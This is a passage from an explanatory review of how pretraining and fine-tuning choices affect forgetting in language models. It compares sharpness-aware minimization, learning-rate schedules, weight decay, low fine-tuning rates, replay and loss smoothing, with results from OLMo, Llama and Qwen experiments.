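Two further measurements suggest that SAM makes the weights less sensitive to changes. At high token counts, rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss two to three times as much in AdamW models as in SAM models. The pretraining loss of SAM models also curved less along the path their weights followed during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM models forgot less because this path was flatter, not because fine-tuning moved their weights a shorter distance.

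### Adding SAM after 4 trillion tokens

Each SAM step needs two gradients, so in the comparisons above, which hold the number of tokens equal, the SAM models used about twice as much compute. To reduce this, Watts and colleagues used AdamW for most of a warmup-stable-decay run and switched to SAM only for the last 10%, while the learning rate decayed. This kept much of the benefit, which fits the evidence that sharpness grows mainly during decay.

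They then tried the late switch on OLMo-2-1B, starting from a checkpoint pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained one copy with SAM and another with AdamW for 50 billion more tokens while the learning rate decayed. SAM's second gradient adds only a little over 1% to the model's total pretraining compute. Before fine-tuning, the copies were almost equal, averaging 42.9 points (SAM) and 43.2 (AdamW) on ten benchmarks.

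| Later change to the model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 40% |

This experiment is the best evidence that a high token count does not make a model permanently brittle. OLMo-2-1B had already been trained past about 2,000 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which OLMo-1B's fine-tuned performance peaked, yet a final phase with about 1% of its tokens still changed how much it forgot. The experiment doesn't show whether SAM made the model as robust as a much earlier checkpoint.

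Most of the 40% figure comes from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, where rounding lowered the AdamW copy's score from 44.0% to 21.6% and the SAM copy's from 42.5% to 35.2%. On the other nine benchmarks, the rounded AdamW copy averaged 2.3 points below the original AdamW scores and the rounded SAM copy averaged 1.9 points below them, a difference of only about 17%. There also seems to have been only one training run for each optimizer.

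### Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay

Developers can also flatten a model without SAM by raising the peak learning rate. Watts and colleagues pretrained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with peak rates from 0.0001 to 0.003. The base model was best at 0.0003, but each further increase, up to 0.003, improved the trade-off between learning StarCoder and forgetting. The pattern was the same under cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules.

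Shortening the learning-rate decay reduced forgetting in the same team's fine-tuning tests, and it also helped with 4-bit rounding. For rounding, a decay over the last 10% of training was better than the 20% that suited the base model. These changes need no extra compute, but they produce a weaker base model. A large model might also become unstable at ten times its usual learning rate, and these experiments are too small to test that. In the closest evidence from larger models, Yano and colleagues found that pretraining without any decay gave better fine-tuned models at up to 8 billion parameters.

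### Weight decay

Weight decay is a different setting from learning-rate decay, despite the name. At every step it shrinks each weight slightly towards zero:

θ_new = θ′ − ηλθ

Here θ is the weight before the step, θ′ is its value after the usual gradient update, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0004 and the common setting λ = 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 17,000 steps, compared with about 1,700 at λ = 1.0.

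In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in weight decay (λ) and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The table shows which tested λ gave the lowest base model loss and which gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

| Model design | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for base loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
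|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the conflict most clearly. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706. Yet both models did better on reasoning after fine-tuning than the one with λ = 0.1. Stronger weight decay in pretraining also helped when the team varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, but they tested this only on models with 20 tokens per parameter.

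The best value after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140, but the team tested only four values at 140. The ratio may not be the only cause, because the learning rate followed a warmup-stable-decay schedule to zero in the models at 140 and a cosine schedule to 10% of its peak in the models at 20. A ratio of 140 is also far below the one at which OLMo-1B declined. Han and colleagues expect that the best value may keep falling with longer training, and that for heavily overtrained models a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the added plasticity.

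Unlike SAM, weight decay mainly improved learning of the new task, and the more plastic models sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning. A very high weight decay does seem to lower general benchmark scores before fine-tuning, although Han and colleagues say that weight decay did not seem to affect them. At 140 tokens per parameter, average accuracy was 61% with λ = 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0.

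To see why plasticity improved, the team looked for differences inside the pretrained models and found three:

- Simple linear classifiers could more easily read the sentiment or topic of a text from the activations of models with stronger weight decay. Models that did better on this test also tended to do better after fine-tuning.
- Stronger weight decay simplified the matrices that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The team counted how many singular values it took to reach 95% of their sum, and λ = 1.0 roughly halved this number in the OLMo-2 models. The matrices that determine what information a head passes on changed much less.
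- The gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text shrank, so the models fitted details of their training text less closely.

The first difference fits well with mechanism reuse. If the information a task needs is already easy to read out, fine-tuning can redirect it without building new features. But the team did not vary these properties separately, so we don't know which of them, if any, causes the improvement.

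### Smaller steps during fine-tuning

A developer who receives a finished model can still choose a lower fine-tuning learning rate, which usually protects general ability with little loss of performance on the new task. Lin and colleagues showed this with a rate of 0.000001 on medical calculations from patient notes and on matching products to shopping queries. In a few of their tests, the lower rate did sacrifice some performance on the new task or still left noticeable forgetting. Earlier studies that reported severe forgetting had often used rates 5 or 20 times as high.

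They also derived an upper limit on forgetting for a given improvement Δ on the new task:

rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²s

Here s is the size of each step's change to the model's predictions, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.15 for s = 0.4 and 0.075 for s = 0.1. In this example, it can't fall below 0.05, however small the steps. That matches what Marek and colleagues saw in their tiny models, where forgetting stopped falling below a certain learning rate. Smaller steps lower the upper limit on forgetting, but that doesn't prove they reduce forgetting itself.

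According to the analysis, most of the damage can come from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so Lin and colleagues tried giving these tokens less weight in the loss. Across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the medical task at the low learning rate, this raised average general performance from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered performance on the new task from 53.4% to 50.1%. In this test, the method therefore reduced forgetting but also reduced learning.

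Joshi and colleagues show that the criterion for choosing fine-tuning settings affects how much earlier ability a model loses. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, the settings with the best chemistry score gained 36.8 points and lost 8.5 points of earlier ability. The settings with the best sum of new and earlier ability gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. On the chemistry and software-tool tasks, a simple search found the settings with the best sum after testing 4 of the 21 combinations. The team also picked three general benchmarks that led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine on chemistry, and these three did so on the software-tool and bar exam tasks as well.

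Most of the lost ability was in tasks where the model had to write an answer, such as code or mathematics. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense stayed comparatively stable. In some cases of apparent forgetting, the model may therefore still have the knowledge but struggle to produce a usable answer. If so, part of the damage might be easier to repair than it appears from the scores.

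Low learning rates also help long-trained checkpoints, as Kim and colleagues showed in tests on OLMo-1B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* recommends the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. That isn't always low enough, since several of Springer and colleagues' small models still lost general ability with longer pretraining when fine-tuned at the rate that worked best for the new task.

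### Replaying pretraining text

Another option is replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning data. Developers usually do this to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also improve performance on the new task.

The team trained 150M-parameter models on 4 billion tokens in total, only 4 million of them from the new domain, which was mathematics, code or instructions. To match the loss reached with the best share of replay, ordinary fine-tuning would need 1.09 to 1.87 times as much new-domain data, depending on the domain. They kept the total number of training steps the same by shortening pretraining, so extra training does not explain the gain.

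Replay helped most when the new domain was absent from pretraining. When the team moved 75% of the code data into pretraining, replay during the last stage no longer helped. Replay also helped larger models on material that was probably rare in their pretraining. In Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, it improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so the team replayed similar public text.

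The experiments did not vary the length of pretraining, and the 150M models had only about 27 tokens per parameter. The evidence for long-trained models comes from Patil and colleagues, who found that constant replay reduced OLMo-1B's decline. A developer without suitable text may be able to replay the model's own output instead. Marek and colleagues found that this nearly removed forgetting even at high learning rates, which need far fewer steps than low ones. The method failed only when pretraining had almost filled the model's capacity.

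Kotha and Liang also tried adding the new data during pretraining, while the learning rate was decaying, rather than in a separate fine-tuning stage afterwards. Separate fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much data from the new domain to match the result. This gain is much larger than the gain from replay, but it has several possible causes. The combined run used a single learning-rate schedule, while separate fine-tuning raised the rate again after it had decayed and discarded the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. The researchers suspect that raising the rate and discarding the averages explain the gain, and suggest that developers fine-tune from a checkpoint saved before decay.

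### Why a gradual transition helps

Loss smoothing, which starts with the pretraining loss and gradually shifts to the new one, kept OLMo-1B's late checkpoints from falling behind. To investigate how it works, Patil and colleagues trained small image classifiers and changed the task in ways that made it clear which part of the network had to adapt. Only the first layer needed to change when they rearranged the pixels, and only the last when they shuffled the labels.

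With smoothing, the networks changed mostly where the new task required it. After the pixels moved, the first layer learned to produce outputs closer to its old ones, so later layers could keep working much as before. After the labels changed, the second-to-last layer kept more of its old representation. Networks trained the ordinary way changed more evenly and reached lower accuracy on both new tasks. In these classifiers, the abrupt start disrupted features that the new task could have reused. The same may be true of OLMo-1B, but no one has compared its layers in this way.

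The old loss is most useful at the start of training. Smoothing over all of training made the small classifiers worse at the new task because they stayed too close to the old data. When a larger pretrained vision model was adapted to new kinds of images, using the old loss for only the first 5%, 10% or 25% of training recovered much of the lost performance on the original task. Gradually removing the old loss gave better results on the new images than constant replay that lasted equally long and stopped abruptly.

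### Costs and use in released models

The remedies differ in what they cost and in which side of the trade-off they improve.

| Choice | Main cost | Largest model tested | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout pretraining | About twice the compute | 150M | Better at equal forgetting | Better |
| SAM in a final phase | Twice the compute for that phase | 1B | Equal by design in the 1B test | Better on three of four datasets |
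| Higher peak rate or shorter decay | Weaker base model | 60M | Better at equal forgetting | Better |
| Stronger weight decay | Sometimes a weaker base model | 4B | Better | Mixed |
| Low fine-tuning rate | More steps, sometimes less learning | 14B | Similar or slightly worse | Better |
| Replay | Twice the steps if half the data is replay | 8B | Better when the topic is rare | Better in OLMo-1B |
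| Loss smoothing | Needs general text and extra compute at the start | 1B | Similar or better | Better |

A developer can combine some of these training choices. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned 60M models with an added penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for pretraining, the SAM model still had the better trade-off. In the two-layer linear theory, this kind of penalty also reduces forgetting, but it always makes the new task harder to learn.

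Well-known released models still follow recipes that aim for the best base model. Watts and colleagues describe OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 as using AdamW with settings chosen to minimize pretraining loss, and Han and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.1 has become a common default. Patil and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT was an earlier example of replay, since it included pretraining text in its reinforcement learning to limit the loss of old abilities.

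Kotha and Liang ask developers to release the weights and optimizer state from before learning-rate decay. SmolLM3's public checkpoints already include weights from its constant-rate phase, so developers can try fine-tuning a pre-decay checkpoint of a 3B model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens.
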